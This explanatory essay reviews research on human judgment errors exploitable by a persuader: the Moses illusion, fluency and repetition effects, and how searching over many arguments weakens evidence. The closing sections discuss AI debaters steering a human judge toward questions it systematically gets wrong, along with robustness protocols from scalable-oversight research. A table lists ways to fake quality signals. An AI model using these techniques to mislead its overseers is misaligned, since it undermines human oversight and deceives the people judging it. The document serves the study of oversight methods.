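When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. This is a semantic illusion, in which a reader overlooks a wrong word that resembles the right one. The error is in checking a premise rather than in drawing a conclusion, but it has the same effect on an argument, because the reader accepts a false statement.

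The Moses illusion is the failure to notice a wrong name or term in a question. When Erickson and Mattson first tested it in 1981, people answered 52% of such questions as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the relevant facts. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, repeated the test in four experiments with 914 people in Germany and online. Each person answered 40 trivia questions, half of which contained an error. The instructions warned that some questions might be unanswerable, and every question included that as an answer option. People still missed the error in 39% to 53% of the altered questions, depending on the experiment.

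Ignorance explains few of these errors. In one experiment, the researchers later asked directly for the correct terms (for example, which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark). When they counted only the questions where people knew the term, the error rate fell from 54% to 52%. Since these people could still give the right name, overlooking "Moses" had not left them believing that Moses built the Ark. A persuader can use the illusion to get a false premise past a reader briefly, perhaps long enough to reach the next step, but the reader may still answer a direct question correctly.

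In the last two experiments, some students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They fell for an average of 7.8 of the 20 altered questions, compared with 8.9 among students without this incentive. They did not give more correct answers overall, but they chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing. The incentive seems to have made them more cautious but not much better at spotting the errors.

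The wording matters more. When Erickson and Mattson put the wrong name at the start of a statement and asked whether it was true, the error rate fell to 26.5%. The wrong name also has to be close in meaning to the right one, so replacing "Moses" with "Nixon" removed the illusion completely. The illusion is also weaker when people know the subject well or when the question is harder to read.

The Moses questions come close to testing the strongest claim about human judgment, that slight changes can make people wrong about almost any question they normally get right. Researchers changed a single word or phrase in ordinary questions, and people failed to notice about half the time. But the researchers chose questions that suited the purpose, and the error was failing to object to a flawed question, which is very different from accepting a false answer to a sound one.

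### What a search could use

A persuader can plan to exploit an error only if it is systematic, meaning that the same kind of step produces the same mistake. *Illusions in Reasoning* (2017) disputes the view of some philosophers that errors in reasoning are only momentary lapses. The card problem is strong evidence against that view, because lapses would lead people to different answers, and all 16 students gave the same one.

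Researchers have also found such errors by automated search. Johnson-Laird discovered the first illusion by accident, when a program that implemented the mental-models theory drew the conclusion "ace" from its simplified models but rejected it using its complete ones. He looked for a bug, then worked the problem by hand and found that the program was right. The researchers then had the program search a vast set of inferences for other cases where the two kinds of model disagreed. They gave some of the results to people, including the problem about Albert, Betty and Charlie, and between 63% and 85% made the predicted mistake. The program served as a surrogate judge, and its errors transferred to people. The search also showed that illusions of this kind are rare, because ignoring what is false usually does no harm. A persuader who has to argue for a particular conclusion may therefore not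 find an illusion that supports it.

Richardson and colleagues used the erotetic theory to generate many more problems. Their program altered and combined known problems until the theory predicted a fallacy, then put the results into stories about subjects such as alchemy. They tested the 383 problems on 38 language models from 2025 and earlier, which gave logically correct answers 41% of the time on average. Among models that users rated more highly, a larger share of the wrong answers were ones the theory predicts people will give. Nobody tested these problems on people, so it is unknown whether all 383 would mislead a human reader. Reversing the order of the premises corrected at least a fifth of each model's predicted fallacies, and about half for many models.

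To mislead many readers with one argument, a persuader needs an error that they share. There is strong evidence of shared errors on particular problems, though many of the participants were university students. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) notes that the vast majority of people draw a wrong conclusion from some syllogisms. People differ more in their susceptibility to semantic illusions, in which they miss a false premise in a question. Some participants in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments missed many more of these premises than others did, so a false premise that one reader misses may be obvious to another.

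There is least evidence on whether a persuader can build such errors into a longer argument about a subject that matters. Illusory inferences do occur in ordinary writing. Johnson-Laird and Savary searched the web for "or else if" and found a professor's notice that absent students would get a zero if their absence was not excused, "or else if" it was excused, other work would count. Read strictly, the notice has the same flaw as the card problem, but the students presumably understood what the professor meant and were not misled.

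Length makes some errors harder to find. Johnson-Laird gives two statements about a pupil of the eye. The first is that it is swollen or dilated but not both, and the second is that it is swollen or not dilated but not both. Most people think that both statements could be true together, although none of the four possible cases allows it. With 100 basic propositions there are 2¹⁰⁰ cases, too many for anyone to check one by one, so a long argument could contain a contradiction that no reader would find this way.

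But each extra bad step gives the reader another chance to object. If readers accept a false premise half the time, and their chances of noticing each one are independent, only one in eight will accept three in a row. Even at the 85% acceptance rate of the Betty problem, only 61% would accept all three. A persuader would usually do better to put a single bad step among many sound ones. This assumes that readers don't check every step with equal care, and the arguments in these experiments were too short to test that assumption.

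## Signals of quality that stop people checking

Readers of a long argument rarely check every step with the same care. People can miss the faulty step in the card and Moses problems even when they look straight at it, but a flaw that nobody looks at can be much cruder and still go unnoticed. A persuader can hide such a flaw by giving readers a reason to stop checking. Several features that usually accompany good arguments suggest that further checking is unnecessary, and a persuader can add them to bad arguments.

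### Clarity as a reason to stop

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity* (2021), starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention. Someone choosing a candidate to vote for cannot follow every relevant question to the end, and needs some quick way to estimate when they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that people often go by a feeling. When a subject feels confusing they keep investigating, and when it feels clear they stop and turn to something else. Nguyen calls this a thought-terminating heuristic. (A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives up some accuracy for speed.)

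Nguyen uses "clarity" to mean the feeling that comes with understanding, which people can have without understanding anything. The feeling could not work as a shortcut if it required certainty that you fully understood something, because you would have to finish the investigation to be certain.

To work out how someone might fake the feeling of understanding, Nguyen looks at what philosophers of science say about real understanding. People who understand a subject see how its facts connect. They have a working model that lets them sort new cases, make predictions and explain the subject to others. Understanding brings two pleasant experiences. One is suddenly seeing how facts that did not fit before belong together. The other is a lasting ease, in which explanations come quickly and each idea leads to the next. A system of ideas built to produce these experiences would have a few closely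 connected categories that are easy to apply, and would supply an explanation for whatever came up.

A manipulator who builds such a system can make the imitation shallow, because it only has to last until the reader stops looking. The manipulator can also aim for clarity alone, while an honest author has to balance clarity against accuracy. Nguyen's mother made a similar point when Nguyen, as a child, asked for fast food. She said that of course it tasted better, because the people who made it did not have to make it nutritious.

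Conspiracy theories are Nguyen's main example. Apparently sincere people disagree about moral and political questions, which is puzzling, and a theory that the other side belongs to a secret plot explains the disagreement at once. The theory may also predict that newspapers and scientists will deny it, so that each denial looks like confirmation. Nguyen adds that believers can explain the denial so easily that they get another feeling of clarity, and so another reason to stop thinking. Some conspiracies are real, and Nguyen claims only that such theories can feel clearer than the evidence warrants.

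The other example, which involves no manipulator, comes from a university where Nguyen once worked. It recorded students' test scores under official "learning outcomes". The scores from one class supported the department's outcomes, which supported the university's, which supported its core values, such as "Community" and "Engagement". Each new batch of scores updated the whole chain. Staff could quickly justify a course and see exactly how it connected to everything else, whether or not a multiple-choice test was a good measure of what students had learned. Those who used the official terms also looked more expert, because colleagues could act on their words immediately. The historian Theodore Porter had already argued that numbers impress people because they seem scientific and objective. Nguyen agrees, but thinks they also impress people because they are easy to work with.

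Nguyen offers all this as a plausible hypothesis that would explain observations from several fields, and says that it needs more empirical testing.

### Why limited readers cannot avoid shortcuts

In a 2022 address, *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen argues that some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. People don't have time to investigate everything, so they have to decide what to ignore, often before thinking about it much. They can't fully investigate each question to find out whether it deserves investigation, so they need quick rules. Any quick rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, and somebody can exploit those cases. People can change the rule, but the new one will have gaps elsewhere.

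Nguyen's rule for buying alcohol is that the better the label looks, the worse the drink. The best small producers tend to care about flavour, not graphic design. The rule works fairly well, though for years it made Nguyen miss an excellent local rye whose distiller had an artist in the family. If enough buyers adopted the rule, companies with good marketing departments would start designing plain labels, and buyers would need a new rule. Nguyen expects this contest never to end.

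Trust in experts works the same way. People consult experts for knowledge they lack, so they cannot check that knowledge directly. They rely instead on signs such as a lab coat, an authoritative manner or a famous university. If institutions vet the experts, people still have to decide which institutions to trust. Experts cannot solve this problem by justifying every decision in public, because many of their reasons make sense only to other experts.

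This argument shows only that every limited judge has some exploitable weakness, even if it's just a rule that fails once in a million cases. It doesn't show that a search would reliably find that weakness. Quick feedback also helps people notice when a shortcut has misled them. Nguyen points out that people discover a bad theory of bridge-building when the bridges fall down. Moral beliefs and beliefs about large social processes can be wrong without any such obvious failure, so people have less chance to notice the mistake.

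### Clear experiences that outlast the evidence

Nguyen assumes that reasonable people will start checking again if they see evidence of a mistake. Nie (2024) argues in *The dark side of clarity* that such evidence may not be enough, because a very clear experience can compel someone to believe something even after they have seen the evidence against it.

Nie calls an experience clear when it seems clear to the person having it that something is true. This differs from confidence. If Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, told you that the theorem was true, you would have good reason to be confident, but the theorem would not seem clearer to you. Following the proof might make it seem clearer.

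Nie reasons that people tend to believe what seems clear to them, and that the clearer it seems, the stronger the tendency. The tendency could therefore become too strong for contrary evidence to overcome. According to Nie, a clear experience both gives a person some justification for a belief and pushes them towards it. Contrary evidence can cancel the justification without removing the push. Evidence also pushes people, but only as far as they appreciate its strength. The stronger push determines what people believe, even when the other side has the better justification and they ought to believe it instead.

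In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads drawn at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines believes they are equal, even though they still look unequal, because the evidence outweighs the appearance. Nie suggests that in some paranoid delusions, patients' experience that people are out to get them is so clear that it outweighs the evidence.

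Nie's case is philosophical rather than experimental. It shows how clear experiences might persist despite contrary evidence, but not how often they do or what produces them. The Müller-Lyer illusion is probably the better comparison for most readers of a misleading argument. The argument may still feel right after they have found the error, but they can reject it anyway. Rejecting it is harder if they know only that somebody else has found an error, because the argument seems clear to them and the objection does not.

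### What repetition does to judged truth

Experiments have tested a simpler idea than Nguyen's, that people treat how easily they take in information as a sign of its truth. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people judge a claim more likely to be true when it is easy to perceive, imagine or remember. This happens even when the ease has an irrelevant cause, such as a colour contrast that makes the text easier to read.

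Repetition is a simple way to make a statement easier to process. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. In a typical experiment, people first see a set of statements and may rate how interesting they are. Later they judge the truth of a longer list that mixes repeated statements with new ones. Researchers usually choose statements that most people don't know to be true or false.

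*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement raised its judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). This figure is corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, probably in part because researchers publish fewer null results. An earlier review had found that a suspiciously high 96% of studies reported a significant effect. Most of the studies also had no preregistered plan. However, studies with a low risk of bias did not give significantly different results from the rest.

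The tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones has also held up in registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw the statements. The effect appeared at every delay, though it shrank over time. Average truth ratings were 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

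Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. The more often people saw a statement, the truer they judged it, but the second showing produced the largest increase and later ones added less and less.

Repetition can make a claim seem slightly less false without leading the average person to believe it. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) asked 296 American adults to rate statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). Repetition raised the average rating from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy statements and from 2.80 to 2.95 for false trivia. All four averages are on the "false" side of the scale. An earlier experiment had found an effect about four times larger for trivia than for conspiracy theories,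 but when Bowes and Fazio matched the two kinds of statement for plausibility, the difference was not significant in their main analysis. Repetition helps a persuader most when the reader is already close to accepting the claim.

The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations when people did an unrelated task at first exposure and 0.47 when they only read or listened. It was 0.10, and not clearly different from zero, when they judged the truth of each statement straight away. This protection seems to wear off after about two days. In some studies, people received cues that particular statements were false, such as later corrections, which on average reversed the effect. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, much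 as a general warning did not help people with the card illusions.

These comparisons fit the idea that ease matters most when people are not checking. But they do not test Nguyen's stronger claim, because the experiments measure how true a single statement seems, not whether a feeling of clarity made someone stop inquiring. The results may also overstate the effect on a judge asked to evaluate an argument, since that judge resembles the participants who assessed each statement immediately.

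### People who know better

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted facts people knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition works only on people who do not know the answer. Later experiments found the effect in children and with extremely easy facts. Even people who accept climate science believed climate-sceptical claims more after repetition.

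Researchers still disagree about why this happens. People might search their memory first, and rely on how easy a statement feels only when they fail to find the answer. Or they might rely on ease first, and search their memory only when a statement does not feel easy. Fazio and colleagues compared mathematical models of the two processes, and the ease-first model fitted their data better.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) found a flaw in that comparison. The memory-first model had more adjustable quantities than the data could determine, because it could not separate the effect of ease from guessing. It also assumed that people can use their knowledge equally well to confirm a truth and to reject a falsehood, though rejecting takes an extra step. With both problems fixed, the two models did about equally well on the existing data. The researchers then tested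 the models in two new experiments, with 324 people in all. They used statements that people clearly knew to be false, because repetition should still sway an ease-first reader on these but not a memory-first reader. The results strongly favoured the memory-first model.

If that is right, knowledge protects people when they recall it, but they can know a fact and still fail to recall it, like the people who knew about Noah but answered the question about Moses. A persuader therefore has some chance of success with well-informed readers, but less when a claim is so plainly false that they recall the right answer at once.

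### Brain science, equations and obscure experts

Other signals, such as mentions of neuroscience, suggest that an author is an expert. Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues tested this one in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. Some explanations were good, and others were circular, only restating the finding. Half of each kind mentioned brain scans or brain regions in a way that explained nothing. On average, people with no training in neuroscience found the circular explanations unsatisfying without these mentions and mildly satisfying with them. The good explanations gained little. The mentions also impressed students on a neuroscience course, but not experts.

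Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) replicated the finding that superfluous neuroscience makes explanations more appealing, but adding pictures of brains had no further effect. A 2008 experiment had suggested that a brain image alone makes an article more convincing. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated it in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people in total, reported in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, and found that the image made little or no difference.

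Kimmo Eriksson ran a similar test with mathematics in *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012). Two hundred people with postgraduate degrees rated the abstracts of two published papers. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of them with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. On average, people rated an abstract more highly with the equation than without it, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not show this preference. The experiment used only two abstracts, so it is weaker evidence than the work on repetition.

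Obscurity can also impress readers, which seems to conflict with the findings on ease. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber suggests that readers who trust an author and cannot understand a passage may conclude that it is too deep for them. They then work hard to find a meaning worthy of the author, and failing to find one increases their respect. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless but profound-sounding statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual guru. When the source was a scientist, 76% rated the statement at or above the midpoint of a credibility scale, compared with 55% when it was a guru. This shows deference to scientists, but the study did not test whether clearer statements would have seemed less credible.

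Easy and difficult writing probably persuade different readers. A reader who is judging the content takes ease of reading as a good sign, but one who has given up on that and is judging the author instead may take difficulty as a good sign. If so, readers cannot protect themselves just by distrusting easy writing, because a persuader can switch to obscure writing.

### Why selecting for a signal makes it misleading

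Each of these signals is useful in ordinary life, and people would often do worse by ignoring it.

| Signal | Why it usually goes with quality | How to produce it without the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ease | People find subjects they know well easier to think about, and a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one | Use stock phrases and a legible typeface |
| Familiarity | Where most statements in circulation are true, a familiar statement is more likely to be true | Repeat the statement |
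| Ready explanations | Someone who understands a subject can explain new cases | Choose a theory flexible enough to explain anything |
| Scientific detail | Many good explanations describe an underlying mechanism | Add details that play no part in the explanation |
| Equations | Using one correctly takes training and forces an author to be exact | Copy one from another paper |
| Difficult writing by an expert | Experts know things that outsiders cannot easily follow | Write obscurely under an impressive title |

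According to an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, which Nguyen cites, ease is a good guide to truth when a person meets more true statements than false ones, and it gets better as the proportion of true statements rises. Trusting ease can therefore help a reader of good textbooks but mislead a reader of propaganda.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 sound arguments are easy to follow, that 20 of every 100 unsound ones are, and that a reader meets equal numbers of each. Then 80% of the easy arguments are sound, so ease is a helpful sign. Now suppose that an editor rewrites all the unsound arguments to be easy to follow and leaves the sound ones alone. The reader now meets 80 easy sound arguments for every 100 easy unsound ones, so only 44% of the easy arguments are sound. An easy argument is now slightly more likely to be unsound than sound, but a reader who has no way of knowing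 about the editor will keep trusting ease as a sign of soundness.

Nobody has to intend harm for this to happen, as with the false proof that passed refereeing. If it is easier to raise acceptance by polishing an argument than by correcting it, a search for arguments that people accept will select for polish, even if the people running it don't know about processing fluency.

Most of the measured effects are small, but they come from signals that researchers chose in advance and gave to everyone. A search could instead match the signal to each reader. Eriksson's equation raised ratings mainly among people outside mathematics, science and technology, so a persuader who knew a reader was a physicist could leave out the equation and try something else.

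## How stronger search weakens the evidence a convincing argument gives

A persuader can try many versions of an argument until one works on a particular reader, then show only that one, without knowing in advance which it will be. The more versions the persuader has tried, the less evidence the successful one gives about whether its conclusion is true.

### One argument or the best of a hundred

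Suppose a judge accepts each argument for a false claim with probability *f*, independently of the others. The chance that the judge rejects all *n* arguments is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge accepts 1% of arguments for false claims and 30% of arguments for true ones. The likelihood ratio is the acceptance rate for true claims divided by the rate for false ones. Multiplying the initial odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds. The last column shows the result for someone who initially thought the claim was equally likely to be true or false.

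| Arguments tried | Chance that one passes, true claim | Chance that one passes, false claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

The judge is equally good at assessing a single argument in every row. The evidence gets weaker because nobody sees the failures. If the persuader published all 100 verdicts, a reader could easily tell a true claim, with about 30 passes, from a false one, with about one. Knowing only the number of failures before the first success would also help. An argument that passes at the first attempt favours the claim by 30 to 1, but one that passes after ten failures counts very slightly against it, because arguments for a true claim would fail ten times in a row less than 3% of the time.

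A more accurate judge delays the problem but does not remove it. If *f* is 1%, a false claim has an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts, and if *f* is 0.1%, within 693. A judge that makes a tenth as many errors therefore only forces the persuader to write about ten times as many drafts. That is a lot of extra work if people have to read them, but much less if a good enough surrogate judge can do the reading.

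The same arithmetic is familiar from medical research. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied it to several teams studying the same question. In one example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. A study has a 60% chance of detecting a real link and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a positive result from a single team makes a link 12 times as likely. If ten teams each run the study and at least one gets a positive result, the formula gives a factor of only about 2.5. (The essay prints 1.5 for this case, which does not match its own formula.)

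The table assumes that every false claim has the same chance with each new argument. If instead half of all false claims have no argument the judge would accept, and each argument for the other half has a 2% chance of passing, a single argument still passes 1% of the time on average. But only half of the false claims can ever be accepted, however long the persuader searches, and the likelihood ratio never falls below 2. We can't infer from the rarity of illusory inferences how many false claims have no argument the judge would accept, because a persuader has other methods too.

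How much evidence a convincing argument gives also depends on whether the persuader has to defend a particular conclusion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies language models that write one program after another until one passes a set of tests. Attempts at the same task are independent, so a program that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. But tasks that need more attempts tend to be harder, and a larger share of the programs that pass their tests are wrong. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they ignored the compute the attempts used. A persuader assigned a false conclusion is less reliable than these models, because everyone it convinces ends up believing something false.

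### When search favours the true side

So far the persuader has searched for any argument that passes. Now suppose the judge scores each argument for persuasiveness, and both sides search equally hard and each submits its highest-scoring argument. The result depends on the spread of the scores as well as their average.

Suppose the scores on each side follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Arguments for the true answer average 1, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Arguments for the false answer average 0, with a standard deviation of either 1 or 1.5. The table gives the average score of the best argument in each case. These numbers are illustrative too.

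| Arguments tried by each side | Best true argument | Best false argument, spread 1 | Best false argument, spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| 27 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 3.51 | 2.51 | 3.76 |
| 1,000 | 4.24 | 3.24 | 4.86 |

The true side keeps its lead of 1 however long both sides search if the spreads are equal, but with the wider spread, the false side overtakes it at about 27 arguments.

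False arguments might vary more because someone defending a falsehood can invent whatever suits the audience, while someone defending the truth has to work with the real evidence. Most inventions will be less persuasive than the real evidence, but a few may be more persuasive than any of it. But an invention also has to fit with everything else the judge knows, which limits the liar too. Nobody can settle the question by reasoning alone, and the answer matters a great deal. If the true side's initial lead were 2 instead of 1, and the spreads stayed at 1 and 1.5, the false side would need more than 18,000 arguments to catch up instead of 27.

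When the spreads are equal, search can even help a judge who knows how many arguments were tried. The judge who accepts 1% of arguments for false claims and 30% of arguments for true ones could raise the pass mark until a false claim again has only a 1% chance of getting any of 100 arguments through. If the scores are also normally distributed, a true claim would then get at least one through about 94% of the time. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 94, compared with 30 for a single argument under the old pass mark.

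The economists Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Strategic Sample Selection*. They compared an examiner who sees one random result with an examiner who sees the best of several and knows it was selected that way. When chance variation follows a normal distribution, the examiner learns more from the best result, because the best of many draws varies less than a single draw (the best of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 1 for a single draw). When it follows an exponential distribution, in which very high values are more common, the best result varies more than a single draw and the examiner learns less.

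A judge usually doesn't know how many drafts a persuader discarded, and the persuader has an incentive to understate the number. Raising the pass mark also backfires if scores for false arguments have the wider spread. With a spread of 1 for true arguments and 1.5 for false ones, and equal numbers of each, an argument that scores 2 is about twice as likely to be true as false. Above 3.5, an argument is more likely to be false than true, and at 5 it is nearly eight times as likely to be false. The judge should therefore be suspicious of the most convincing arguments, but can't tell at what score to become suspicious without knowing both distributions.

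Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more formal version of this for best-of-*n* selection, in which a program generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the errors in the scores are normal and equally variable for good and bad answers, generating more answers never lowers the winner's average true quality. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, a long enough search can do worse than picking at random. Rare but very large errors can also spoil the selection. In a simulation in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), choosing the best of up to 65,536 candidates kept improving true quality when errors were normal. When errors came from the Lévy distribution, which produces far more extreme values, selection never raised true quality significantly.

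Real scores seem to behave better than the worst of these cases. Gui and colleagues tested 13 models that score answers in place of people, on five sets of tasks with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were no less accurate than the answers overall. The six exceptions all involved programming, and in the worst, choosing by score lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. But these answers, written by language models, were meant to be correct. A persuader assigned a false conclusion produces only false arguments, and their scores could be distributed very differently.

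The same study shows why testing a judge against only a few attempts can be misleading. A flaw confined to the highest-scoring fraction δ of answers has little effect until *n* is about 1/δ. If the flaw affects one answer in 10,000, the best of 100 answers will have it about 1% of the time, and the best of 10,000 about 63% of the time. A judge that holds up against 100 attempts could therefore fail badly against a persuader who makes 10,000.

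Even when all the candidates are equally good, selection favours those the judge overrates. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) illustrates this with ten people bidding for an object that is worth the same to all of them. Each bids their own estimate of its value, and the highest bid wins. Someone whose estimate is exactly right wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, the winner among many equally sound arguments will probably look better to the judge than it is.

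### Measuring how hard a persuader has searched

Researchers usually measure the strength of best-of-*n* selection as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using the natural logarithm. The result is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The formula estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the arguments that survive selection with those the persuader would have produced without it. The formula gives 0 nats for one argument, 1.4 for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.2 for the best of 500. Each further tenfold increase in *n* adds about 2.3 nats.

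Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, not the exact value that many earlier papers had assumed. It is nearly exact when the persuader is unlikely to produce the same argument twice, but it can be far too high when there are few possible arguments. If a persuader has only two arguments and produces each half the time, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

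The measure puts best-of-*n* selection and training on the same scale, but the two can differ in danger even at the same divergence. Choosing the best of *n* can make any particular argument at most *n* times as common. Training has no such limit, and can turn an argument that a model almost never produced into one that it produces nearly every time. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for a broad class of scores with occasional extreme values, best-of-*n* selection avoids the severe failures that training can produce, even when the training carries a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

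### Natural questions and the questions a persuader chooses

In all the examples above, the judge's error rate on a given kind of argument is fixed, and the search exploits it. A trained persuader can also change the kind of question the judge has to answer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two ways a measure can fail when a search selects for high scores. In the milder one, a high score partly reflects luck, and anyone who knows this can correct for it by discounting high scores. In the other, the search reaches cases so unusual that the score no longer correlates with quality at all. This failure is harder to anticipate because the measure may have worked well on every case tried before.

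Geoffrey Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, applies a similar distinction to human judges. Irving, who works on AI safety at the UK AI Security Institute, co-invented debate, in which two AI systems argue about a hard question and a person decides who won. The question may break down into far more small questions than people could ever answer, so the debaters follow one line of disagreement until they reach a small question that a person can answer directly.

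Suppose that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of small questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Irving points out that this assumption means little until we say which questions we are counting. We could count a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that reach the judge once the debaters have trained to win. These can be extremely different. If people get 1% of natural questions wrong, debaters who have learned to steer towards that 1% could give the judge a question from it almost every time. The judge would then be wrong almost every time, while still being just as accurate on ordinary questions.

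If no question becomes more than *k* times as common as it was in the natural distribution, the judge's error rate can rise to at most *k* times ε. Choosing the best of ten complete sets of questions could therefore raise an error rate of 1% to at most 10%. But a trained persuader may make some questions thousands of times more common, and then this limit gives no protection.

Researchers can record the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, so they always know the induced distribution. They may not know the natural distribution, because it is unclear which questions count as normal. For either distribution, researchers are still assuming that people are right on all but a fraction ε of the questions.

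### Letting an opponent overrule the judge

Irving proposes accepting only arguments that would survive the judge's errors wherever those errors occur. In a debate, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

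If Alice's case depends on one judgement, Bob marks that question and wins. She needs enough separate support that Bob can't overturn her case within his allowance. Irving states that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors. If people are wrong on no more than that fraction, Bob could mark all of their mistakes, so Alice cannot win by exploiting them. However, Alice also loses when her statement is true but she has no argument that robust.

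What Bob can do depends on the choice of distribution. If the limit applies to natural questions, he can overrule a whole class of questions that people rarely meet, so Alice has to argue from familiar ones. This prevents the steering problem, but it also makes it hard to establish anything new that depends on unfamiliar questions.

Bob's rule would be far too large to write down. Irving suggests making a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff says whether to reject each question, and is reset each time so his answers cannot depend on earlier ones. The organisers check a sample of natural questions to make sure he does not reject too many. However, Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to let him do it gradually during the debate. It is also unclear how well the protocol works when the debaters have limited computing power, as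 real AI systems do.

Wei Dai, who had raised the possibility of adversarial arguments in 2018, asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. But many important questions have no source of correct answers, so nobody can count how often people get them wrong.

Dai also worried that few statements would have a robust enough argument. Dai's example was a debate about whether a computer program will ever stop running. A hypothetical device that always answers such questions correctly replaces the human judge. Bob could overrule the device on every program relevant to this one, because those programs are a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice could then win only if she could prove her answer without the device. Dai was not sure how closely this resembled questions put to human judges.

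Irving replied only on the choice of ε, and suggested two ways to make it. One is to put some of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and more time, and see how often their answers differ. This would give some idea of ε if the distribution of questions is known, which Irving conceded is hard. The other, which he admitted "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress on a task, then lower it a little.

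Neither suggestion fully answers the objection. Comparing quick answers with careful ones can reveal mistakes that people correct with more effort, but not blind spots that experts share. The estimate of ε would therefore be too low where a persuader has most to gain. Developers can raise ε only as far as the work allows, which may not give them enough protection. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, added that people make more errors when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their errors in a predictable direction. If so, the persuader can change ε.

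A later paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of which arguments are robust. It describes a debate about whether most of 99 research papers support a claim. If Alice says that 66 of them do, but most of the 99 do not, at least 17 of her 66 must fail to support it. Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 94% chance after ten such checks, by the same formula that applies to a persuader's repeated attempts. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob wins by showing that her argument is this fragile. They prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on asking people questions and uses no other information about how they judge.

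This saves Bob from checking everything, but his method still relies on people answering the final small question correctly. If Alice can fill her list with papers whose flaws people always miss, random checks will not expose her.

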